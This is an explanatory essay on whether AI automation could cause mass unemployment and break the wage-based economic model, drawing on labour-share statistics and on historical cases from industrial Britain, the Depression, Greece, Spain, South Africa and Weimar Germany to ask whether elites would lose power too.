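# Economic collapse and mass unemployment under AI automation, and whether elites would lose power too

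## What would it mean for an economic model to break?

Economic collapse through AI automation is a scenario in which software and robots take over so much paid work that the economic model of industrial societies stops functioning. In the usual account, mass unemployment comes first, followed by falling sales, governments running out of money and political upheaval. Part of the debate is whether company owners, the highly paid and those who govern would keep their position or lose it along with everyone else. Economists, AI researchers and political writers have each worked on parts of the question, but they disagree on the answer and often mean different things by collapse.

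The phrase "economic model" has two meanings. Economists use it for a set of equations, such as one that predicts wages from the number of machines per worker. In politics and everyday speech it means the way a society makes its living, and people who ask whether AI could break the economic model mean this second sense. In industrial countries, that model is an arrangement in which most people live on wages, spend them on what firms sell, pay taxes and can withhold their labour.

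A society's economic model, as distinct from an economist's theoretical one, breaks when it stops working and ordinary policy does not fix it within a few years. Ordinary policy means governments' usual responses to a slump, such as lower interest rates, unemployment benefit and extra public spending. The time limit excludes even severe recessions, as long as the jobs come back.

### The four jobs that wages do

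Wages distribute income, fund demand, supply the tax base and give workers leverage. A large enough loss of wages would therefore hurt households, firms and governments at the same time.

Sharing out income comes first, because most households' only sizeable claim on what the economy produces is a wage. Economists measure that claim with the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. The rest is capital income, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) officially defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. That share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). (The Bureau earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%,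 so it must since have revised that figure upward.) Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, puts the share in the early 1950s at 65%.

The Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole country, and by that measure workers received 49.6% in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. Writing about AI often uses a third figure, around 60%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, gives this as the US labour share and describes it as stable for over a century. The figure is higher because it comes from an international dataset that also estimates what the self-employed earn by working. The claim of stability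 fits poorly with the Bureau's series, which has fallen twelve points in about seventy years. Most of that decline happened before modern AI existed, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among its causes.

Households then spend what they earn, and their spending is most of demand, the total that households, firms and governments spend on goods and services. *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a table in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, puts US consumer spending at 67.9% of GDP in 2024. People also spend pensions, benefits, dividends and borrowed money, so wages do not pay for all of it. The share peaked at 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression, because business investment had collapsed and consumers made up a larger slice of a much smaller economy. It was lowest, at 48.4%, in 1944, when the government was buying for the war, so households are the usual main source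 of demand but not the only possible one.

The third job of wages is to generate tax revenue. In the 38 mostly rich countries covered by the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7% and corporate income tax 11.9%. Personal income tax also falls on dividends, pensions and the profits of the self-employed, so only part of it is a tax on labour. The OECD (2025) split personal income tax revenue by source for 29 countries. Income from employment was the largest source in all of them, and in 15 it supplied between 60% and 80% of the total. Applying that range to the average country and adding social contributions suggests that taxes on labour bring in roughly 40 to 45% of revenue.

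Figures for particular places are higher. The European Commission's *Data on Taxation Trends* puts labour taxes at 51.2% of EU tax revenue in 2023, against 21.9% from capital. The journalist Chris Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, gives 46% for the United Kingdom and just over 67% for the United States in 2024. The American figure probably includes all personal income tax, even what investors pay, because payroll taxes make up only 24.8% of combined federal, state and local revenue, according to the Tax Foundation. Even so, governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and that reliance has grown recently. According to the OECD (2025), labour taxes raised its members' average tax revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024.

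Governments also depend on wages through VAT and other consumption taxes, which shoppers pay largely out of their wages. These taxes supply another 31% of revenue in the average OECD country. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore warn that AI able to do virtually all paid work may gradually erode both main tax bases, labour income and human consumption. Dorrell adds that revenue would shrink just as the newly jobless needed support.

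Leverage is the function of work that statistics capture worst. Workers have it because employers and governments need their labour, and they use it individually by quitting and together by striking. Americans quit 3.4 million jobs in September 2026, about twice the 1.6 million that employers ended through layoffs and discharges, according to The Tribune. Dorrell describes two strikes in which automation was at issue. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI output as source material. The following year, US dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won only protections against fully automated equipment. Both groups could bargain because the studios and ports could not yet run without them. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to whole societies. People influence economies and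 states explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because those systems need human labour and thought to function. They argue that the implicit influence goes unnoticed because it has never been absent.

Money could also reach people through a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. A generous UBI could take over two of the four jobs, sharing out income and funding demand. But the state would need something else to tax to pay for it, and recipients without jobs could not strike if the state decided to cut it. A country where most people lived on a UBI would no longer have a wage-based economic model, even if its citizens were comfortable. An economic model can therefore break without a catastrophe, and the society might end up better off.

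### Unemployment, underemployment and the labour share

Headlines about AI and work tend to conflate the official unemployment rate, the "jobs gap" and mass unemployment. The unemployment rate counts people who have no job, are available for one and have recently looked. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, projects that the global rate will hold at about 4.9% in 2026, according to Lennon (2026) in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. The agency's broader jobs gap counts everyone who wants paid work and cannot get it, including those who have stopped looking. It will reach 408 million people this year, according to People Matters, a human resources publication. Mass unemployment means that a large share of people, roughly 20% of the labour force or more, want work and cannot find it.

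Underemployed people have work, but with fewer hours, lower pay or lower skill than they want and could do. Underemployment is common, and the unemployment rate doesn't measure it. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that 57.9% of the world's employed people in 2025 worked informally, without contracts, protections or reliable income. This gives a rough sense of how much bad work a low unemployment rate can hide. Not all of these workers would call themselves underemployed, but few have the steady job that "employed" suggests in a rich country.

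Finally, the labour share measures how much of total income goes to workers, not how many people work. An imaginary town with a labour force of 100 shows how the three measures can diverge. In the town, 95 people work full time for $60,000 a year, so wages come to $5.7 million out of a total income of $9.5 million. The town then faces three different shocks, each considered separately from this starting point.

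| | Starting point | Orders fall and firms lay off 15 people | Firms put 19 people on half hours and half pay | Machines raise output and owners keep the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without a job | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| People on half hours who want full time | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Total wages | $5.70m | $4.80m | $5.13m | $5.70m |
| Total income | $9.50m | $8.00m | $8.55m | $11.40m |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

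The layoffs cause mass unemployment, but the labour share stays the same because output and total wages fall by the same proportion. The cut in hours leaves a fifth of the town's workers underemployed while unemployment stays at 5%. When the machines arrive, nobody loses a job, hours or pay, but the labour share falls by ten points.

The United States in 2026 looks most like the town with the new machines. Its labour share is at a record low, but unemployment stood at 4.2% in September, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), and hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter. Workers can therefore receive a smaller share of output even at full employment, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that jobs are vanishing. We need the theory of wages to judge whether that share could fall far enough to break the economic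 model while most people still had jobs.

### The argument in steps

The claim that AI could bring down elites along with everyone else has several versions and no single author. Its basic steps are as follows.

1. Societies have survived extreme inequality, and some have lived for decades with a quarter or more of their workers jobless.
2. So joblessness alone, even on a mass scale, does not break an economic model.
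3. A break needs displacement that is too fast and too broad for people to replace the wages they lose.
4. In that case the elites who depend on the same arrangement fall too.

Step 1 is historical record. Step 2 also relies on simple arithmetic. When a quarter of the labour force is out of work, three-quarters still earn, spend, pay taxes and can strike, so wages still serve their four functions, though for fewer and unhappier people.

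Both the speed and the breadth of automation matter in step 3. Speed depends on the displacement rate, the share of jobs that automation removes in a given period, compared with the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month. If machines remove jobs slowly, the unemployed can find new ones about as fast as others lose theirs. Breadth determines whether other jobs are available. A bookkeeper can retrain as a care assistant if AI has taken only office work, but not if robots have learned care work in the same few years. Step 3 requires only that new wages, or some other income in their place, fail to arrive in time, so it can happen before full automation, the state in which AI and robots can do every economically useful task at a lower cost than people.

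Step 4 treats elites as a single group, but there are at least three. Owners of capital live on profits, interest, rent and the rising value of what they own, which normally depends on people buying what their firms sell. Well-paid professionals and managers live mainly on very large wages, so software that can do a lawyer's work threatens the lawyer much as automation threatens a clerk. Rulers are the people who command states or leading AI companies. A head of state needs revenue and obedience, and the head of an AI company also needs alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its makers or users intend. One person can belong to two groups, as a surgeon with a large share portfolio does, but the groups stand to lose different things for different reasons.

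Step 4 is also ambiguous. Some people who hold that a true collapse takes the elites down are defining collapse. On their definition, if the same families, firms and officials end up on top, nothing broke and the old order only became more unequal. No evidence could refute step 4 read this way, because a case in which the elites survive would not count as a collapse. The open question is then whether a collapse in this sense could happen at all.

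Others treat step 4 as a prediction. They define a break without mentioning elites (wages stop serving their functions and policy cannot repair the damage) and then forecast that elites would lose their position as a result. This forecast could be wrong. A country could have hardly any wage earners while the owners of the machines, protected by a loyal police force, live better than before. It is a mistake to show only that wages could fail and then conclude that the rich must lose their position because that is what a break means. Keeping elites out of the definition avoids this mistake and allows the forecast to hold for one elite group and fail for another.

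Elites could lose power without losing money. Disempowerment means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues, who write about humanity as a whole, distinguish a relative form, in which people stay wealthy but their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative form is the one to watch for among elites. A deposed king on a generous pension has suffered it, and so would a shareholder who still received dividends but whose vote no longer affected what the company did.

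## How have societies survived great inequality and long joblessness?

People who doubt that mass unemployment would end an economic or political order usually point to Britain during the Industrial Revolution, the United States in the 1930s, Spain and Greece after 2010, and South Africa today. Huge numbers of workers in each place lost pay or jobs, for years and sometimes for generations. But governments still collected taxes, courts still enforced contracts, and owners mostly kept their property.

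### Britain, about 1790 to 1840

Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay after inflation) rose by only 12%. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, the socialist who in 1845 described manufacturers growing rich while most workers stayed poor. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

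Allen uses investment to explain why wages first lagged behind output and later caught up. New machinery made capital scarce and therefore profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of these profits in more mills and machines. Around 1850, once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise in step with output. Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% to about half and returned to its old level by 1900.

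Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, redid the sums with newer data and got a milder result. Output per worker rose by 38%, and the labour share barely moved. It was 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860, a year for which Allen had 44.4%. Most of the disagreement comes down to prices. The labour share is

labour share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

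so the price in the formula has to be the price of what the country produces. Allen had no good index of that and used workers' cost of living. But workers spent their money largely on food and rent, while Britain was producing vast amounts of cotton cloth that got cheaper every year. A wage that bought hardly any more bread could still cost an employer a lot more cloth.

In Crafts's version, profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of rent, so the losers were landowners, the established elite of the time. Crafts concludes that economists need a different historical example of technology badly damaging labour's share. If that is right, the Engels' pause is a weaker precedent than it looks, because workers as a whole were gaining slowly and never suffered a large fall in their share of income. Historians also disagree about wages, and the estimates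 Crafts lists for real earnings growth between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%.

Handloom weavers fared terribly, whatever happened to the average worker. Spinning machines came first, and the plentiful, cheap yarn they produced made weaving at home a well-paid trade. The number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Meanwhile, factories began to install power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' earnings stayed at around 120. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

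Few weavers left the trade, because there was little other work. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and some 250,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1834. They were underemployed rather than jobless. Their pay collapsed while power looms were still rare, with only 14,150 in 1820. Crowding in a trade that anyone could learn quickly and the slump after the Napoleonic Wars probably contributed. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), Allen dates the wage collapse to the 1820s and argues that the weavers' earlier high pay helped cause it, by making even a slow and clumsy power loom worth developing.

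British textile workers petitioned, marched and broke machines. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the practice spread north. In March 1812 Parliament passed *The Frame Breaking Act*, whose preamble describes the existing penalties as ineffectual. The government sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. A textbook account, Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, gives figures of 12,000 soldiers deployed and sixty to seventy Luddites hanged. In August 1819 the Manchester authorities used force to break up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, mostly to middle-class men, so factory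 owners gained political power long before weavers did.

### The United States in the 1930s

The economist Stanley Lebergott estimated that American unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to 8.7% in 1930, 15.9% in 1931 and 24.9% in 1933, when about 13 million people were out of work. Michael Darby, another economist, counted people on government relief jobs as employed and got 20.6% for 1933. The rise took less than four years, which is fast for a depression but slow compared with spring 2020, when the job losses took weeks.

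Voters replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932, and Roosevelt's government changed many of the rules of the economy. It took the dollar off gold and insured bank deposits in 1933, and set up a stock market regulator in 1934. In 1935 Congress gave unions a protected right to organise and created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, and in 1938 it added a national minimum wage. The top rate of income tax rose from 25% in 1931 to 79% in 1936, and union membership roughly tripled between 1933 and 1940.

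The United States kept its constitution, its election calendar and private ownership of industry through the Great Depression. The main share index lost nearly nine-tenths of its value between 1929 and 1932. Shareholders who held on paid higher taxes afterwards and had to deal with unions, but they still owned their firms. The country changed its leaders through an ordinary election. The government also used force when it felt threatened. In July 1932 soldiers drove thousands of jobless war veterans out of Washington, where they had camped to demand early payment of a promised bonus.

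New Deal reforms did not restore full employment. Unemployment was still 14.6% in 1940, and it took war orders to bring it down to 1.2% in 1944. The recovery needed customers, and once the government ordered ships and aircraft in huge numbers, factories hired unemployed people because no machine could do those jobs without them.

### Spain and Greece after 2010

Spain's unemployment rate rose from about 8% in 2007, just before its building boom collapsed, to about 27% in early 2013. Greece's rose from under 8% in 2008 to nearly 28% in 2013. Unemployment among people under 25 passed 50% in both countries and came close to 60% in Greece. The overall annual rate stayed above 20% in Spain from 2011 to 2015 and in Greece from 2012 to 2017, and the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter.

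Voters punished the established parties. Pasok, the Greek centre-left party, won 44% of the vote in 2009 and under 5% in January 2015. Over the same period Syriza, a party of the radical left, rose from under 5% to 36% and formed a government. Spain's two main parties together won 84% of the vote in 2008 and 51% in December 2015. In the 2015 election, Podemos, a left-wing party less than two years old, and its allies won a fifth of the vote. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, entered the Greek parliament in 2012 with about 7%. In 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation.

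Neither democracy fell, and both countries stayed in the European Union and the euro. Greece's rulers still lost some of their power. Syriza took office promising to end the spending cuts that foreign lenders required, but within seven months it accepted a third bailout that required more of them. Its ministers had their offices, their salaries and a fresh mandate, but they could not set their own budget.

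### South Africa now

South Africa has lived with mass unemployment longer than any of the others. Its official rate has not been below 20% this century. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 33.7%, with 16.8 million people employed and 8.6 million unemployed, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026).

That count leaves out 3.7 million people who have given up looking for work. IT-Online's *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* (2026) gives the national statistics office's broader rate as 44.0%. This rate also counts people who are available but not searching, or searching but not yet available. Adding workers who have too few hours raises it to 46.3%. Among people aged 15 to 34, even the narrow official rate was 47.3%. Only about 40% of working-age South Africans have a job of any kind.

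Inequality is just as extreme. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. South Africa's was 0.63 in a 2014 household survey, the highest of any country in the World Bank's data. The state softens this inequality with cash. By 2025 it was paying social grants to about 19 million people, mostly children and pensioners, and a smaller grant of 370 rand a month (around $20) to roughly 8 million working-age adults with little or no income. Together, the recipients made up more than two-fifths of the population.

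The African National Congress (ANC) has governed South Africa since the first democratic election in 1994, but it is losing support. It won 40% in the 2024 national election and had to share power. In the local elections of November 2026 it got less than 31%. allAfrica's *South Africa's ANC Hit by Worst-Ever Performance in Local Elections* (2026) attributes this to anger about water and electricity shortages. The party now controls 54 of 213 councils, down from 122, and coalitions will have to run 138 (Steyn, *South Africa*, 2026). Turnout rose from 46% to 52%, so at least some people are still expressing their discontent by voting.

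South Africa's economic model is close to breaking but has not clearly broken. It fails a very large minority, with about 13 million people unemployed or on the edge of the labour market, and decades of policy have not changed that. Yet it still works for the country as a whole, since wages make up roughly half of national income and personal income tax is the government's largest source of revenue.

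### What held these societies together

Families supported many of the jobless. Unemployed Spaniards and Greeks moved back in with their parents or never left, and some households lived on a grandparent's pension. In South Africa a single wage or grant often feeds several adults. Informal work also helped, though less than one might expect in South Africa, where the formal sector employs 12.3 million of the 16.8 million workers. That is a high share for a country at its income level, and people who would be selling things on the street elsewhere are jobless there.

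States also paid people directly. The largest American relief programme, the Works Progress Administration, employed over three million people at its peak in 1938. Greece, which could no longer borrow from private investors, kept paying pensions with money from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. Emigration also eased the pressure, with more than 400,000 Greeks leaving during the crisis years. When these measures were not enough, states used force. Riots in South Africa in July 2021, after the jailing of the former president Jacob Zuma, left more than 350 people dead, and the government authorised deploying 25,000 soldiers.

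The jobless themselves were often quiet. The classic evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed at the start of the Depression. According to Marcus in *Austria*, Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, proposed studying the village to settle an argument on the left about whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic.

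In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe how ten psychologists began fieldwork in the village in late 1931 and spent some 120 working days there. They did not want to turn up as reporters, so they handed out second-hand clothes, ran a sewing class and provided medical help. Through this work they collected household accounts, meal records, library figures and villagers' written records of how they had spent the day. From a hidden spot, they used a stopwatch to time people walking along the main street. The men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often, because the women still had households to run.

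In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) reports that the villagers responded to unemployment mostly by withdrawing. Loans from the free library fell by half. People stopped reading newspapers even when they got them for free, and left political organisations that charged no fee. Denunciations of neighbours went up. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups and listed each group's attitude alongside its average monthly income.

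| Attitude | Share of villagers | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: wants cut down to what they could bear | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken: no thought for present or future | 39% | 23 schillings |

*The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939), a later summary, reports that 23% of families were unbroken, 69% resigned and 8% broken. The earlier numbers may describe only the hundred or so families that the team examined closely, while Oeser's cover every family. Resignation is the most common state in both versions, and neither shows any sign of revolt.

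An elite could take only limited comfort from Marienthal, for two reasons. First, Lazarsfeld did not think the resignation would last. It varied with income, so the calm depended on continued relief payments. These shrank the longer a person was out of work, and he expected a psychological collapse once they fell far enough. Second, apathetic people do not defend the existing order any more than they attack it. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) shows that the study contributed to arguments that the unemployed were as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries. When Jahoda returned to the village in late 1933, Austria had an authoritarian government.

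Marienthal was also one village with one employer, and Lazarsfeld wanted follow-up studies of places where the jobless lived among people with work. Its unemployment figure is uncertain. Lazarsfeld wrote that all but eighty people had no work, while the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* puts joblessness at about half of the workers and three-quarters of the families.

### How far the precedents reach

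These cases are all ones in which the society survived. Any one of them refutes the claim that mass unemployment always destroys a political order, but estimating how often it does would require counting the failures too, such as Germany, where unemployment was comparable and the republic fell in 1933. Pueyo's *When AI Takes Our Jobs* starts from a different precedent, the revolutions of 1848, in which impoverished French workers rose up and revolt spread across much of Europe. Pueyo concedes that the economic trigger was different from automation. The old rulers had regained control in most countries by the end of 1849, but France did lose its king. If 1848 was part of the same industrial upheaval that hit the handloom weavers, then Britain's calm was partly due to conditions particular to Britain.

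A bigger difficulty is that in all these places human work was still what the economy ran on.

| | Worst point | Time taken to reach it | Work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Handloom weavers' pay down 59% | 14 years | Labour share in the early 1840s of 45% (Allen) or 59% (Crafts) |
| United States | 24.9% unemployed, or 20.6% if relief jobs count as work | Under 4 years | Three-quarters of the labour force |
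| Spain | About 27% unemployed | About 6 years | 73% of the labour force |
| Greece | Nearly 28% unemployed | About 5 years | 72% of the labour force |
| South Africa | 33.7% unemployed, 44.0% on the broader rate | Above 20% all century | About 40% of working-age people |

Nearly everything that kept these societies going was paid for, directly or indirectly, by other people's wages. A family can support an unemployed son if the daughter has a job. South African grants come largely from taxes on workers and on what they buy. Street traders need customers with money, emigrants need a country that is hiring, and Greece needed lenders whose own economies were in better shape. If automation removed most paid work in many countries at about the same time, all of these supports would weaken together. Policing is the exception, because governments could fund it from other revenue (some oil-funded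 states hardly tax wages at all), and it might need fewer loyal officers if machines took over part of the job.

South Africa is the closest test we have, since most of its adults already have no job. It is decent evidence that a state can survive with 40% of working-age people employed, but extending that conclusion to 10% or zero is guesswork. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, saw that full automation would be different. Acemoglu and Johnson recount that he told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but wrote in a letter two years later that machines able to do all the work would leave no demand for labour.

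A heavily automated society would be better placed than any of these in one respect. In America in 1933 and Greece in 2013, unemployment rose because output had collapsed, so there was less to share. Full automation should bring more output, and a government that could tax the owners of the machines would find it far easier to support the jobless than Greece did. But such taxes could be hard to pass. American workers won pensions and union rights in the 1930s through both votes and strikes, and people without jobs could vote but not strike.

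## When social orders did collapse, what brought them down and what became of their elites?

Germany's slump in the early 1930s was about as deep as America's, but its democracy did not survive. The number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, according to Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*. Dorrell puts Germany's 1933 unemployment rate at just over 30%. American democracy survived joblessness on a similar scale, so something else must help decide whether a political order survives. Some scholars of revolution point to pressure from the poor, while others point to a state running out of money as its elites fall out with each other.

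### Pressure from below

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), begin with a rich minority that controls the state and a poor majority that could seize it. Revolt is costly, because the fighting destroys part of the economy. In the simplest version of their model, it pays the poor to revolt when

elite's share of income > share of the economy that the revolt destroys

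Suppose the elite takes 40% of all income, leaving the poor with 60%. If a revolt destroyed a quarter of the economy and the poor took everything left, they would gain, with 75% of the original total. If it destroyed half, they would have only 50% and be worse off than if they had not revolted.

An elite facing a revolt that would leave the rebels better off can repress it or try to buy it off. A ruler can hand out money while crowds fill the streets, but everyone knows the payments may stop once the crowds go home. Extending the vote is a more believable promise because it gives the poor a say over future taxes. On this account, elites concede democracy to avoid losing everything. But the more unequal the country, the more elites have to fear from voters, and the more attractive repression or a later coup becomes. The model therefore predicts that democracy will arrive mostly in countries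 with moderate inequality.

Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, checked this theory against every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. They wrote a short history of each case and asked whether poorer groups, or organisations acting for them, had threatened the rulers, and whether the rising cost of repression had then pushed the rulers to give way. Even when they gave the theory the benefit of the doubt, conflict over distribution played a part in only 55% of the transitions in one dataset and 58% in the other. As they tightened the definition of democracy in the second dataset, the figure fell to 48% and then 42%.

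The details also fit the theory badly. Nearly a third of the transitions happened in the most unequal third of countries, where elites should have been most determined to repress. Depending on the measure of inequality, between 57% and 75% of those transitions involved the kind of mass pressure that elites there were supposed to crush. Fewer than a third of the reversions to dictatorship came from conflict between rich and poor. More often, one faction of the army or the governing class had turned on another. Haggard and Kaufman looked only at countries where the regime did change, so their numbers don't measure how often the poor pushed for change and lost.

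Inequality does seem to matter for a milder kind of failure, in which an elected leader wears down the courts, the press and the electoral authorities without a coup. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and counted 23 such episodes. Based on the Gini coefficient alone, they estimated that the chance of being in the middle of one in any given year was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for the United States and 31% for South Africa. The link held when they controlled for national income and political polarisation, when they measured wealth instead of income, and when they compared each country only with itself at other times. Countries that had been democracies for a long time were no better protected.

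Schechtl (2025) nevertheless calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares whole countries and measures income rather than wealth. Rau and Stokes's checks address some of these concerns, though 23 episodes is a small sample to generalize from. Erosion also falls far short of collapse, as South Africa, one of their cases, shows.

### Trouble at the top

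Poor people have had reasons to revolt in most societies for most of history, but they have seldom succeeded. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol therefore asked what was different in France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China in the decades after 1911. Each country's monarchy had come under pressure from stronger foreign rivals and needed more money and a better army. In France and China, landed elites blocked the reforms this required, and in Russia the army disintegrated in the First World War. Peasants could then take the land because the state could no longer stop them.

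Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, found a similar pattern in England in the 1640s and in Ming China. Population growth pushed up prices, which ruined governments living on fixed taxes and multiplied the number of educated men competing for the same posts. Peter Turchin, who trained as a biologist and now builds mathematical models of history, turned the idea into an index:

political stress = popular distress × competition among elites × the state's financial distress

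Because the three terms multiply, stress stays low if any of them is close to zero. Mass unemployment raises the first term directly. On this view, whether it brings down a government depends on how united the elite is and whether the state can still pay its soldiers.

### How the German republic fell

The German case has elements of both theories, and the unemployed played a smaller part than people tend to assume. The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and more than 37% in July 1932. The secret ballot makes it hard to establish who cast those votes. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) used election results and occupational data for 681 areas covering nearly all of Germany. The totals for each area set limits on how many people in each occupation could have voted Nazi. For example,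 if 635 people in an area voted Nazi and 247 people there were domestic workers, anywhere from none to all of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. The paper combined these limits with a statistical model to estimate the probable number within them.

The unemployed voted for the Nazis less than the country as a whole. In Catholic areas they leaned towards the Communists, and in Protestant areas many chose the Social Democrats. The Nazis drew disproportionate support from people hurt by the slump but at little risk of unemployment, such as self-employed shopkeepers, domestic workers and people helping in a family business. Blue-collar and white-collar workers with jobs voted roughly like the average German. King and colleagues had to estimate 24 unknown numbers for each area from 11 known ones, and they don't regard their results as definitive. They estimate a Nazi vote of over 90% among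 self-employed people in the hardest-hit Protestant areas, which is hard to take literally. But other historians had already found that the unemployed leaned left, so that part of the result is fairly safe.

Two further studies suggest that bank failures and government policy turned a depression into a political disaster. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) examines the 1931 failure of Danatbank, the lender at the centre of the German banking crisis, and compares places by how much their firms had relied on it. Incomes fell by 14% on average, and by a further 6 to 8 percentage points in the exposed towns. The bank's failure also increased Nazi electoral gains there by as much as 2.5 percentage points, with a larger effect in cities with a history of anti-Semitism.

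Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied the spending cuts and tax rises that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning imposed by emergency decree between 1930 and 1932. Using election results from about a thousand districts and a hundred cities, they found that the Nazis won more votes where austerity was more severe, even when they compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. An increase of one standard deviation in austerity was associated with an increase of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote share. Where health spending fell furthest, death rates were higher and the Nazis gained more. Neither the bank failure nor the cuts can fully explain a 19-point rise in under two years, but both involved choices and accidents that another government might have avoided.

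The slump gave Hitler a mass following, but it took a quarrel among the people who ran the state to make him chancellor. In the November 1932 election, the Nazis' share of all eligible voters fell from 31.1% to 26.5%. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler two months later, after a group of conservative politicians led by Franz von Papen persuaded him that they could control Hitler. They were trying to outmanoeuvre Kurt von Schleicher, another conservative, who was chancellor at the time.

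### Shut-out professionals and shut-out voters

Turchin has applied the argument about elites to AI by comparing workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors replaced them. This caused no political trouble, because horses have no power. American men without degrees had some power, but employers and governments weakened their unions and legal protections, and their pay stagnated from the late 1970s. They responded mostly by voting for populists. In Turchin's reading of history, discontent becomes revolution only when it is organised by "counter-elites", educated, ambitious people with useful contacts who have failed to get the positions they expected.

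AI could produce many frustrated would-be elites at once, since it can do work that used to require an advanced degree. Turchin worries most about law graduates. A law degree is the usual way into American politics for people who are not rich, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. The US had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 per thousand by 2010. In 2020, about a quarter of new law graduates started on around $190,000 and about half on around $60,000, with hardly anyone in between, so many were already disappointed before chatbots arrived. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and warns that past societies in this position usually had a revolution, a civil war or both.

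The list of famous revolutionaries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out the far larger number of frustrated lawyers who never led a revolution. Spain after 2010 is a better test. Many of its jobless young people were graduates, and university lecturers founded Podemos to speak for them. That is close to what Turchin would predict, except that Podemos ran in elections and became a junior partner in a coalition government. Counter-elites seem to need a weak state as well as an angry public to go further. Turchin accepts that the United States also has fewer people in the age groups most likely to rebel than it did in the late 2010s, though he does not think age is the main driver of unrest.

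Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a spring 2026 essay by political scientist Andrew Hall, considers how ordinary voters would react to an economy in which AI raises output while destroying jobs. In a normal recession nearly everyone loses something, and Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had lost heavily along with farmers and the unemployed. In an AI boom, owners would get visibly richer while others lost their jobs, and voters would be furious at being shut out.

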